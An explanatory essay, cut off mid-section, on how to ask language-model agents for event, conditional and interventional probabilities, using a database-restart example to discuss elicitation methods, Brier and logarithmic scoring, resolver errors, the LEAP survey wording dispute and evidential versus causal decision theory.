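# Asking language models for event probabilities, action-conditional outcomes and beliefs about their own causal effect

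## The questions and a worked case

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Researchers ask these models how likely future events are, such as a bill passing or a company missing its sales target, and compare the probabilities they give with what happens. In questions of this kind, the model has no influence on the outcome.

A language-model agent can run commands, change files and send messages through the software around the model, so an evaluator may ask it about an outcome that the agent itself could cause or prevent. "How likely is this?" could then reasonably mean how likely the outcome is overall, how likely it is if the agent acts, or how likely it is if the agent does nothing. These three probabilities can differ widely, and an answer of "20 percent" does not show which one the model gave.

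Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, has an example of why the difference matters in practice. A coding agent writes and runs a change to the structure of a database. The change is valid and does what the user wanted, but it also silently drops a constraint on which other services depend, and the damage arrives a step or two later. An agent that is to avoid this has to predict the state that its own action will lead to, including the indirect effects. (Madapathi's experiments use small synthetic systems and no language models, so they are no evidence on how well such agents predict.)

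### The database case

Take a simpler database problem. An agent looks after the database behind an online service. An alert has come in, connections are piling up, and the agent has one remedy at hand, which is to restart the database. Let Y be the outcome "the service goes down within the hour" and A the action "the agent restarts the database now". The two courses, restart and no restart, are the two branches of the case. Three numbers describe it:

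- P(A) = 0.8. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent, starting from the same logs and the same alert, restarts the database in 80 percent of runs and leaves it alone in the rest.
- P(Y|do(A)) = 0.10. With a restart, the chance of an outage is 10 percent.
- P(Y|do(not A)) = 0.60. Without one, it is 60 percent.

In 1,000 hypothetical runs from that same starting point, the agent restarts the database in 800, and the service still goes down in 80 of those. In the other 200 the agent does nothing, and the service goes down in 120 of those. The total is 200 outages in 1,000 runs, so P(Y) = 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20. This is the event probability, the probability that Y happens, averaged over whatever the agent and everyone else may do.

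The conditional probability P(Y|A) is the probability of Y among the cases in which the agent acts. Of the 800 runs with a restart, 80 have an outage, so P(Y|A) is 0.10. The interventional probability P(Y|do(A)) is the probability of Y when someone outside forces the action. Forcing the restart in all 1,000 runs, including the 200 in which the agent would have held back, leads to 100 outages, a probability of 0.10. Blocking the restart in all 1,000 runs leads to 600 outages, a probability of 0.60. The effect of the action is the interventional probability under action minus the one under inaction, here 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50, which means the restart makes an outage less likely.

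The do() notation marks an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines intervening on something as setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves all other causal processes alone. Its example is a gas grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas and the igniter. If somebody instead pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the meat cooks according to the new flame, while the gas knob stays where it was. In the database case, the usual cause of a restart is the agent's own choice. The intervention do(A) removes that cause, so the restart happens whatever the agent would have chosen, and the events of the hour then follow as usual. Because do(A) sits to the right of the bar, it can be mistaken for an ordinary condition. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, stresses that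 the two are fundamentally different, since conditioning represents an observation and do() represents an action.

In this case the two probabilities are equal, since ten percent of the runs with a voluntary restart end in an outage, as do ten percent of the runs with a forced one. According to Madapathi, the two agree when the forecaster conditions on the action and the full state of the system, and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome. The database case meets these conditions by construction, because only chance in the agent's word choice determines which runs include a restart. The probabilities would differ if a hidden fault caused both restarts and outages.

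Forecasting research has begun to use the same division. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) built a forecasting test on the strategy game Freeciv. They distinguish forecasts of P(Y), forecasts of P(Y|X) that rest on natural variation across many simulated games, and forecasts of P(Y|do(X)), for which they alter a saved game and let it run on. They chose a game because the real world has only one history. If the agent restarts the database one evening, nobody can observe what would have happened that evening without the restart.

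### Getting a probability out of a language model

The numbers so far describe the database. An evaluator also wants the model's own estimate of each one, and the obvious way to get it is to ask. The evaluator writes "What is the probability that the service goes down within the hour?" and takes the number from the reply. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025), a study of how models judge conditional statements, obtains conditional probabilities this way. The method lets the model reason before giving a number and requires no access to the model's internals, but the number comes without a breakdown and may change from one reply to the next. Studies also use different answer formats. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) has the model answer yes or no and add a rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to a range of 0 to 1.

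Another method uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An evaluator who can see these values can average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, as *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* also does. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a finer version. Once the model has written "0.", this version takes the probabilities of the ten possible next digits and uses them to weight the midpoint of each digit's range. If a model puts 0.7 on the digit 2 and 0.3 on the digit 1, the estimate is 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.22.

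The probability of the token "No" is the probability that the model writes "No", which can differ from the probability it states for the event. A model that puts the outage at 20 percent may write "No" almost every time. Token probabilities also depend heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took the answers of five open models on four question-answering datasets, held each answer fixed, and varied only the surrounding prompt. The average token score of the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 in the prompt under which the models had produced them. Token probabilities can also be only weakly related to stated confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), an answer's token probabilities explained only 4.9 percent of the variance in the model's stated confidence in that answer. Both results concern confidence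 in answers to questions, not forecasts of events, so the exact figures may not carry over, but they are a good reason not to use one measure as a stand-in for the other.

The evaluator can also ask the same question many times and count the replies, but for event forecasts the count may not match the model's estimate. A model that estimates a 20 percent risk of an outage could answer "no" a hundred times out of a hundred, because "no" is the best single answer, and the count would then put the risk at zero. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a similar result for air travel. When Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, named one destination per query, the replies formed what the study calls degenerate distributions, whereas a single request for the whole distribution produced a much richer one. Repeated sampling does suit P(A) in the database case, because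 P(A) concerns what the agent does, and 80 restarts in 100 runs measure that directly.

### "A restart helps" and "my restart would help"

It is natural to call the model's probability for Y its belief, and the word need not imply much about the model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden quantity that an observer infers from a model's outputs. They test whether one number per case is enough to predict a model's responses to many differently worded questions and decisions about that case. When it is, "the model believes there is a 20 percent chance" is a useful working description of its reports and behaviour. They also find that stated probabilities measure this number relatively well, especially in highly capable models, which is a reason to simply ask for them. It is harder to establish whether the number explains what an agent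 does, and using the working description doesn't require a view on whether the model is conscious.

Some beliefs in this sense are about causes, and two kinds of causal belief are easy to confuse. "A restart prevents outages" is a general causal belief, which a model could learn from an administrator's manual. "My restart would prevent this outage" is a self-causal belief, because the model represents an outcome as depending on its own action.

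The self-causal belief does not follow from the general one by logic alone. The outage has to be of a kind that a restart fixes (a restart clears stuck connections but does little for a full disk), and the model has to connect the command it is about to issue with the restart that the manual describes. A model could explain correctly why restarts work and then, as the agent handling the outage, give the same outage probability whether or not it was about to restart anything.

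In the database case, a model with a self-causal belief should give two different interventional probabilities, 0.10 and 0.60 if it has the facts right. The difference alone doesn't prove that the model has this belief, because a model that took "the agent" to be some other system could get both numbers right without representing its own role.

### Scoring the answer

Once the hour is over, somebody establishes whether the service went down. Forecasters call this resolving the question. The evaluator can then score the forecast, usually with the Brier score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives it as (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.20 scores 0.04 if the service stays up and 0.64 if it goes down. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the paper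 behind the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, uses the Brier score for language models, and Lee and colleagues use it for their yes-or-no questions.

Its attraction is that it is proper. Under a proper scoring rule, reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. Under a strictly proper rule every other report does worse in expectation, so that, as *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) puts it, a forecaster would expect a penalty for misreporting. The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. Let q be the true probability and p the report. The event happens with probability q and then costs (1 − p)², and otherwise the cost is p²:

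Expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The reported probability p does not affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. *Foresight Arena* (2026), another forecasting benchmark for AI agents, relies on the same result. For the outage, where q = 0.20, reporting 0.20 gives the lowest expected loss, 0.16. Reporting 0.10 raises the expected loss to 0.17, and reporting a noncommittal 0.50 raises it to 0.25.

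Many scoring rules that look sensible don't make q the single best report. If the evaluator uses the absolute difference between p and y instead of its square, then with q = 0.20 the expected loss is 0.20 + 0.60p, and the best report is zero. Accuracy only checks whether the forecast fell on the right side of 0.5, so it gives 0.01, 0.20 and 0.49 the same score. Paleka and colleagues accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the primary measure on yes-or-no questions.

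Properness gives a person with money at stake a reason to be honest, but it is less clear that it gives a language model one. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) remark in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that it is difficult to offer a model a credible incentive in a simulation. Developers can train a model on the score, in which case the score does shape its answers. Without such training, the Brier score is still a sound measure, because on a given set of questions the forecaster with the lowest expected Brier score is the one whose forecasts have the smallest average squared distance from the true probabilities.

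### Three models that answer 0.20

Suppose we ask three models the plain question, "What is the probability that the service goes down within the hour?" All three assign probability 0.8 to a restart and answer 0.20, but each predicts a different effect from restarting.

| The model's view of the restart | Outage risk if it happens | Outage risk if it doesn't | Effect | P(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
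| It prevents a likely outage | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| It makes no difference | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| It is the only source of danger | 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.20 |

These are three points on the line 0.8a + 0.2b = 0.20, where a is the outage risk with a restart and b is the risk without one. Every pair of probabilities on that line gives the same answer, so the effect a − b can lie anywhere between −1 and +0.25, and the event probability doesn't determine even its sign. The model's estimate of how often it restarts may also differ from 0.8, which widens the range further.

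The Brier score can't distinguish the three models on this question either, even though only the model in the top row is right about the database. If outages occur in 20 percent of runs, each model has an expected loss of 0.16, the lowest possible without further information.

The difference matters when an operator has to make a decision. Suppose she reads 0.20 as a mild risk, concludes that the database will be fine without intervention for an hour, and withdraws the agent's permission to restart it. The risk would stay at 0.20 if restarts made no difference, and would fall to zero if restarts were the danger. In this case it triples to 0.60, because the 0.20 already took into account the restart she has now forbidden.

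## What a Brier score measures when the question is vague

The operator in the last example misread a correct forecast. A model can similarly misread a question and get a bad Brier score for a probability that is right for a different question.

A scoring rule is proper only for the event that the resolver marks. In the proof for the Brier score, q was the probability that y is 1, and y is whatever the resolver records. The report with the best expected score is therefore the probability of the resolver's event, even if the evaluator or the model interpreted the question differently.

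### A right belief with a bad score

Suppose the evaluator asks "How likely is an outage?" and the resolver checks the monitoring log an hour later. The agent could restart the database or leave it alone, so q is 0.20. A model with correct beliefs about the database could still reasonably give any of three answers.

If the model thinks the question is about what will actually happen, it answers 0.20 and has an expected loss of 0.16. If it thinks the evaluator wants to know how dangerous the situation is without a restart, a natural question after an alert, it answers 0.60. Its expected loss is then 0.16 + (0.60 − 0.20)² = 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.50 to everything. If it assumes it will perform the restart, it answers 0.10 and has an expected loss of 0.17.

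The model that predicts restarts make no difference also answers 0.20, so its expected loss is half that of a model that is right about both branches but reports its probability for inaction.

The same reports do better or worse depending on what the resolver marks:

| Report | Resolver marks the actual course (q = 0.20) | Resolver marks a forced restart (q = 0.10) | Resolver marks a blocked restart (q = 0.60) |
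|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Misreading the question raises the expected Brier score by the squared difference between the probability the model reported and the probability of the event the resolver marked. The increase is therefore largest when the action has the most effect on the probability. If restarts made no difference, every reading would give 0.20 and the vague wording would not affect the score. This is why ordinary forecasting questions, about bills and company sales, don't need to name a branch.

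A loss of 0.16 is large by the standards of forecasting benchmarks. Paleka and colleagues work through a dataset in which half the questions concern rare events with a 5 percent base rate. On those questions, a forecaster who always reports the base rate has an expected loss of 0.0475, and one with perfect foresight has a loss of zero. A single misreading of the outage question therefore adds more loss than perfect foresight would be expected to remove on three rare-event questions.

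Checking calibration as well, as Paleka and colleagues recommend, doesn't reveal the cause. A forecaster is well calibrated if, among the questions to which it gave a probability near p, a share of about p come out yes. A model that keeps estimating the risk of an outage without a restart will give 0.60 in cases where outages follow only 20 percent of the time, so it will appear to exaggerate the danger. An engineer could convert every 0.60 to 0.20, which would improve the score but discard a correct estimate of the risk without a restart.

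Picking the model with the best score from one evaluation creates a further problem. Suppose a test has many questions whose answers all depend on the same restart, such as whether orders fail or customers complain, and each event is as likely as the outage, both with and without the restart. If the restart happens, a model that assumed it would and answered 0.10 throughout averages a Brier score of about 0.09, while a model that answered 0.20 averages about 0.10. If the restart doesn't happen, the averages are about 0.49 and 0.40. Answering 0.20 gives the better expected score, but it scores worse whenever the restart happens, which is in four evaluations out of five.

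Paleka and colleagues describe the same effect with coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether a series of flips lands heads two thirds or one third of the time. A forecaster who always reports one half is calibrated, but one who bets on the hidden coin's outcome and guesses correctly is expected to score better. They note that it's unclear whether current language models use such strategies, since the models aren't very consistent. But an evaluator who selects the top scorers could end up selecting for such bets even if no model makes them strategically.

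### Hedging between two readings

A model might also notice that the question is ambiguous. Say it gives even odds that the resolver will mark the actual course, where the risk is 0.20, or a course with restarts blocked, where the risk is 0.60. For a report p, its expected loss is

½[0.16 + (p − 0.20)²] + ½[0.24 + (p − 0.60)²]

The derivative of the expected loss is (p − 0.20) + (p − 0.60), which is zero at p = 0.40. Reporting 0.40 gives an expected loss of 0.24, against 0.28 for reporting either 0.20 or 0.60. If the model assigns probability w to the evaluator using the blocked-restart reading, the best report is 0.20 + 0.40w, which rises from 0.20 to 0.60 as w goes from 0 to 1.

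In one sense 0.40 is honest, because it is the model's probability that the resolver will mark "yes". But the model's probability of an outage isn't 0.40 on either reading of the question. Someone who sees only the number can't distinguish this model from one that is certain the question is about the risk without a restart and puts that risk at 0.40.

Switching to another proper scoring rule doesn't help, because under any such rule the best report is the overall probability that the question will be marked "yes", which is 0.40 here. Developers who reward a model with a proper score on vaguely worded questions are training it to blend its probabilities for the different readings. A model without such training may answer using only one reading. Its answer then at least reflects a belief about that reading, though the evaluator won't know which reading it used.

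### When the resolver makes mistakes

Even a carefully worded question can be resolved incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues point to repeated mistaken or disputed resolutions on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. They also cite an error rate of 1 to 5 percent in an earlier dataset for which a search-based AI system looked up the answers.

Suppose the resolver gets the answer wrong with probability e, whichever way the event went. A "yes" mark then arises in two ways, from a real event correctly marked or from a non-event wrongly marked:

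P(marked yes) = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = q(1 − 2e) + e

This is the report with the best expected Brier score. With e = 0.05, the best report for an event with a true probability of 0.02 is 0.068, more than three times the true probability. For the outage, 0.20 becomes 0.23. All reports move towards one half, and those near zero or one move furthest.

Ignoring this and reporting the true probability adds little to a forecaster's Brier score. The extra loss is e²(1 − 2q)², which is at most 0.0025 when e is 0.05. Misreading the outage question added more than sixty times as much.

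The logarithmic score is much more sensitive to wrong marks. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the marked result, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If an event has a true probability of 0.001 and the error rate is again 5 percent, honestly reporting 0.001 has an expected loss of about 0.35, nearly all of it from the occasional wrong marks. Reporting 0.051 lowers the expected loss to about 0.20.

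One might reply that such extreme probabilities are rare in real datasets. To meet this objection, Paleka and colleagues analyse a case in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an error rate e, a forecaster who reports every true probability has an expected logarithmic loss of ½ + e. They compare this with "clamping", in which the forecaster never reports anything below a threshold t or above 1 − t. The best threshold is

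t = 2e / (1 + 2e)

and it reduces the expected loss by 2e − log(1 + 2e), which is positive for every error rate between zero and one half. At e = 0.05 the forecaster should never go below 0.091 or above 0.909, and the loss falls from 0.550 to 0.545. So clamping always beats honesty in this setting, though at realistic error rates not by much. Shifting every report to q(1 − 2e) + e does slightly better than clamping, at 0.543, as it should, since that is the true probability of the mark.

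All of this assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions and do not depend on what the agent did. The second assumption can fail when the agent acts on the system. Restarting a database takes it offline for a moment. Suppose the resolver's software counts any interruption, however short, as the service going down. Then all 800 runs with a restart count as outages, along with 120 of the 200 runs without one, and the best report for the plain question is 0.92. The apparent effect of a restart is now 1.00 − 0.60 = +0.40, so a remedy that prevents outages appears to cause them. An adjustment that uses the same error rate for every run cannot correct this.

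### Three questions in one survey item

People also run questions together, including professional designers of forecasting surveys. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey in which AI experts, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public predict the progress and effects of AI. An early round asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) as the best match for the general level of AI progress. Long descriptions of the scenarios followed the question.

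The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), originally reported this as a "23% chance" of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that respondents had not given a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote does not mean she has a 55 percent chance of winning the election, and her chance can't be worked out from the vote share alone.

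The blogger titotal took up the objection in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025) and identified three different versions of the survey question. The report's text presented the result as the chance that progress will be rapid. A footnote described the question as asking for the chance that the panel will choose "rapid". The question itself asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid".

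The three can have quite different answers for the same expert. In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. She expects the panel to choose "rapid" with probability 0.90 if progress is rapid, and 0.20 if it isn't. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or 36 percent. If she instead thinks the panel has a 10 percent chance of being wrong whether or not progress is rapid, her probability is 0.23 × 0.80 + 0.10, or 28 percent. This is the same formula as for resolver errors, with the panel as the resolver.

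For the share, titotal imagines a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 if it weren't. The survey scored answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average weighted by probability, about 21 people or 37 percent. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the more likely of the two figures, 13 people or 23 percent (which matches her belief about progress only by coincidence). The post gives 20 and 11 people, which don't quite follow from its inputs, but with the corrected figures the best answer still depends on the scoring rule. A respondent would have to know the rule and do this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and titotal doubts that many did.

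The item ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't repeat the question at the end. One respondent, a forecaster with a strong record, commented that he had answered the wrong question. Nobody knows how many others did, so the 23 percent can't be converted into a probability.

A LEAP report author replied to Bouchard and defended presenting the figures as probabilities, on the grounds that the item used intersubjective resolution, in which a group's later judgement settles the question, and that this let the researchers score the answers and reward accuracy. The defence has some merit, because if the panel were certain to be unanimous and right, the share choosing "rapid" would be either 100 percent or zero, and the best answer under squared error would equal the probability of rapid progress. But the survey told respondents that reasonable people might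 disagree with how it described the scenarios, so a unanimous panel was unlikely.

Ezra Karger of the institute gave titotal another reason for asking about the panel. A stubborn respondent might call progress rapid whatever happens, and asking what his peers will say separates his own view from theirs. titotal answered that one question can't separate the two. Someone who says there's a 50 percent chance that the panel picks "rapid" may think that rapid progress is 50 percent likely and that the panel will judge it correctly, or he may think that the panel answers at random.

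By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the report's results, since several pieces of evidence supported each main finding. titotal accepted that this was one of 18 items, though it was one of the few about AI progress in general and readers were likely to quote it. An automatically generated summary under the announcement still uses the old reading, giving experts' "23% chance" of very rapid progress.

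### Wording an item

titotal's proposed replacement has several parts. It asks directly for the chance of each scenario, then for the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of the panel that would agree if progress did turn out to be rapid. The direct question can't be scored objectively but shows what the expert believes. The others can be scored, and seeing them all together makes it harder to mistake one for another. This is a suggestion, not something titotal tested.

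A later LEAP item is also much more precisely worded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the probability panelists gave that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, under a definition that sets thresholds for performance and cost. A separate question asked what year this would happen, if it does. The median expert gave 80 percent and 2050. The wording specifies what would count as a yes, by when and who decides. The 80 percent is still a forecast of the panel's agreement, so someone who distrusts the panel shouldn't read it as the probability that such an AI will exist.

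The evaluator of a database agent has more to specify, because each vague term can change the answer a lot. If the alert comes at 14:40, "within the hour" could mean by 15:00 or by 15:40. If nobody restarts the database and the risk is constant from minute to minute, the probability is about 0.26 by 15:00 and 0.60 by 15:40. "If you do nothing" also leaves open whether somebody else might restart the database. If an engineer would restart it half the time, with the same effect as a restart by the agent, the risk is 0.35 instead of 0.60.

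A workable item could begin by defining an outage as at least five consecutive minutes of unavailability in the monitoring log between 14:40 and 15:40, with the engineer on call deciding any unclear case. The five-minute minimum keeps the restart's own brief interruption from counting. Three separate questions can follow:

- *Event probability:* "You and the staff are free to act as you normally would. What is the probability of an outage?"
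- *With a restart:* "An operator's script restarts the database at 14:40, whatever you would have chosen. What is the probability of an outage?"
- *Without a restart:* "The operator blocks every restart, by you or anyone else, until 15:40. What is the probability of an outage?"

An evaluator who wants to know what happens if the agent acts by its own choice needs another wording, because "if" can have more than one meaning here. A long prompt should repeat the question at the end, after the logs and definitions, which the LEAP item did not do.

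The evaluator can also ask the model to restate the question before giving a number, including who may act, until when, and what would count as a yes. If the restatement describes the wrong branch, the evaluator has caught a misreading that the score alone would have hidden. A correct restatement is weaker evidence that the model answered the right question, since the model may ignore the restatement when it produces the number. Restating may also lead the model to consider a branch it would otherwise have overlooked, in which case it may answer better than it does in ordinary use.

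An easy way to check whether a model understands the question is to include a branch that settles the outcome. If the operator will shut the service down at 14:50 and keep it down for half an hour, the probability of an outage is practically 1, and a model that answers 0.20 isn't using the description of the branch. A model that passes can still be wrong about restarts, but its error is then about how the database behaves.

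Even when the event is worded precisely, the answer format can affect the forecast. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the same institute on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 percent when respondents gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they filled in "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. The LEAP author replied that this reflects the difficulty of eliciting very small probabilities more than question phrasing in general. That may well be right, and an outage risk of 0.20 is far from the range where that difficulty is greatest, but an evaluator can easily use the same format for every branch. The evaluator also needs to check separately whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, and whether they remain so when the prompt changes.

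The evaluator should score each question separately. A model that gives the correct probabilities for the database has an expected loss of 0.16 on the event question, 0.09 on the question with a restart and 0.24 on the one without, because some outcomes are more uncertain than others. If one model is given more questions about blocked restarts than another, its average will be worse even if both would give the same answer to every question. Models can be compared fairly only if they answered the same questions and those questions were resolved the same way.

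It may not be possible to score all three on a live system. The event question always resolves, since something happens during the hour whatever the agent does. But the operator deciding whether to let the agent restart the database needs the other two, and a single hour can resolve at most one of them. The LEAP researchers had a similar problem: they couldn't score a forecast of progress itself, so they asked about the panel's future vote.

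## What "if the model acts" and "if it does not" mean

So far the agent has restarted the database at random, so the outage risk has been the same after a chosen restart as after a forced one. An agent that reads the logs first will mostly restart databases that already have problems, so the two risks will differ.

### Restarts that look harmful and help

Suppose that half of all alerts come from a severe fault, say a memory leak, and the other half from a harmless spike in traffic. The logs contain signs of the fault. The agent restarts the database in 90 percent of the runs with the fault and 10 percent of the runs without it. A restart halves the risk of an outage in both cases, from 0.8 to 0.4 with the fault and from 0.10 to 0.05 without it. The forecaster (possibly the same language model in a separate session) gets the alert but not the logs.

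In 2,000 runs, the outages come out like this:

| | Restart | No restart |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 360 outages in 900 runs | 80 in 100 |
| No fault | 5 in 100 | 90 in 900 |
| All runs | 365 in 1,000 | 170 in 1,000 |

The bottom row gives the conditional probabilities, P(Y|A) = 0.365 and P(Y|not A) = 0.17. Nine tenths of the restarted databases had the fault, compared with one tenth of the others, so this row alone does not show that restarts double the risk.

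Forcing the restart in every run leaves the fault where it was, in half of them:

P(Y|do(A)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225

P(Y|do(not A)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.45

The effect of the restart is therefore −0.225, while the difference between the two conditional probabilities is +0.195. Both calculations use the same four risks and differ only in the weight they give to the fault. The conditional probability weights it by 0.9, because a restart is evidence of the fault, while the interventional probability weights it by 0.5, because a forced restart is not.

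An operator who bans restarts on the strength of 0.365 against 0.17 raises the overall outage risk from about 0.27 to 0.45.

The fault is hidden only from the forecaster. A forecaster who had read the logs and recognised the fault would answer 0.4 and 0.8 on either reading, so the two readings would no longer conflict. An evaluator therefore has to keep track of what the model had seen when it gave its probability, as well as the wording of the question.

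### Which wording asks for which number

"Given that you restarted the database" presents the restart as a fact that the forecaster has learned, and a good forecaster will consider what it implies about the logs. "If you were to restart" normally means keeping the database as it is and changing only the restart. But English also allows "if you were to restart, that would be because the logs looked bad, so an outage would be likely", and this reasoning leads back to 0.365. "Suppose an operator forces a restart, whatever you would have chosen" rules out that reasoning because it gives the restart a cause unrelated to the fault.

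| Wording | Quantity | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Given that you restarted" | Conditional probability | 0.365 |
| "Given that you did not restart" | Conditional probability | 0.17 |
| "If you were to restart" | Usually the interventional probability | 0.225 |
| "Suppose an operator forces a restart" | Interventional probability | 0.225 |
| "Suppose an operator blocks every restart" | Interventional probability | 0.45 |
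| "You restarted. If you had not" | Risk without a restart, in the runs where the agent chose one | 0.73 |

The last row, which is easy to confuse with the one above it, covers only the runs that the agent chose to restart. Nine tenths of these runs have the fault, so the answer is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.73. We can use this number to judge the agent's past restarts, which cut the risk from 0.73 to 0.365, but not to predict what a restart would do after an arbitrary alert.

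The wording "if you restart" is probably the worst choice, since it can mean almost any of these. An evaluator who wants the conditional probability could ask, "Of the runs in which you read the logs and decide to restart, in what share does the service go down?"

"Restart" can also mean either issuing the restart command or completing the restart. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, a post about prediction markets, points out that forcing an attempt at something difficult differs from forcing its success. If the command fails in a fifth of the runs that have the fault, leaving the database unchanged, the outage risk is 0.265 when an operator forces the command and 0.225 when she forces a completed restart.

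### How models judge "if A, then B"

Careful wording helps little if models don't treat conditionals as questions about probability. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* tested whether they do on four open models, a small and a large version each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, using 144 conditional statements set in 12 everyday situations. The first half of each statement either supported the second half ("If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned"), made it less likely, or was irrelevant to it.

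The models rated, from 0 to 100, how probable each "if" sentence was, how acceptable it was, and how probable its outcome was after a separate supposition ("Suppose Mark is wearing socks. His TV will be working"). The study took the third rating as the model's conditional probability. If models read "if" purely as conditional probability, the three ratings should match.

The models' ratings of "if" sentences did not generally match their conditional probabilities. Conditional probability influenced the ratings in every model, but relevance also influenced them in most models. Ten extra points of conditional probability raised the rating by an estimated 6.5 points in the large Llama and 2.1 points in the large Qwen. The large Qwen also rated sentences an estimated 30 points higher when the "if" clause supported the conclusion than when it was irrelevant, while the difference for the large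 Llama was 1 point. People are also sensitive to relevance, and more systematically than the models. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

In the database example, this matters most when the restart has no effect. If the service stays up in 80 percent of runs whatever the agent does, the probability that it stays up given a restart is 0.80. A model could still rate the sentence "if you restart, the service will stay up" much lower because the restart doesn't affect the outcome. An evaluator would then mistake a judgement about relevance for a forecast. It is safer to state the supposition first and then ask for the probability of the outcome on its own.

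These models are from 2024, and newer ones may handle "if" better. The supposition format also doesn't separate the two readings of the restart, because "suppose you restart the database" doesn't specify why the restart happened, just as "suppose Mark is wearing socks" doesn't specify why he put them on.

### Scoring conditional estimates against data

Conditional probabilities are practical to use because anyone with enough records can compute them. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and Andreas) takes this approach, using three datasets on jobs, company finance and health to build a benchmark of 178 statistics. Of these, 159 are conditional on one to three randomly chosen attributes. A typical item asks for the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in the blood. Such combinations are unlikely to appear in a model's training text, so the model has to estimate.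 It gives a probability distribution for the answer, and the benchmark compares this with the value in the data.

The six models tested, the newest from 2025, gave estimates about as accurate as those based on five randomly drawn records. OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than a five-record estimate on 74 percent of the health statistics, 51 percent of the finance statistics and 37 percent of the job statistics. All the models tended to overestimate.

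A good score on such a benchmark shows that a model can predict which things occur together. The average weight of people who take a depression medication is weak evidence of how the medication affects weight, because they differ from people who don't in many other ways. Similarly, if an evaluator scored answers against the log of 2,000 runs, a model that answered 0.365 and 0.17 would get the best possible expected score but might still treat restarts as a cause of outages.

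*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, 2025) tested models on distributions in real populations and found that they did poorly. It cites a theorem about the gap between observational and causal knowledge to conclude that the models' knowledge of interventions must be limited too, an inference I'd treat with caution.

The interventional probabilities for the database, 0.225 and 0.45, don't depend on how often the agent restarts it, so a model could learn them from a manual or reports of experiments without any information about the log of past runs.

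### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers disagree about which of the two probabilities should guide a choice. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) formalizes both positions. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of an outcome conditional on the action, P(Y|A), while causal decision theory uses the probability of the outcome under an intervention that sets the action, P(Y|do(A)).

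The hidden fault alone does not refute the evidential theory. The theory would favor leaving the database alone if the agent had only the overall figures, 0.17 without a restart and 0.365 with one. But under this theory an agent conditions on everything it knows, and this agent has read the logs. If the logs show the fault, restarting gives the agent no further evidence about it, so the agent compares 0.4 for restarting with 0.8 for leaving the database alone. Both theories then recommend the restart.

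The evidential and causal readings differ when the choice is still evidence about something it doesn't cause, even after the agent has taken everything it knows into account. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls problems "Newcomblike" when an action is evidence about the world beyond its causal effect. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor with a very good record has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has otherwise left the box empty.

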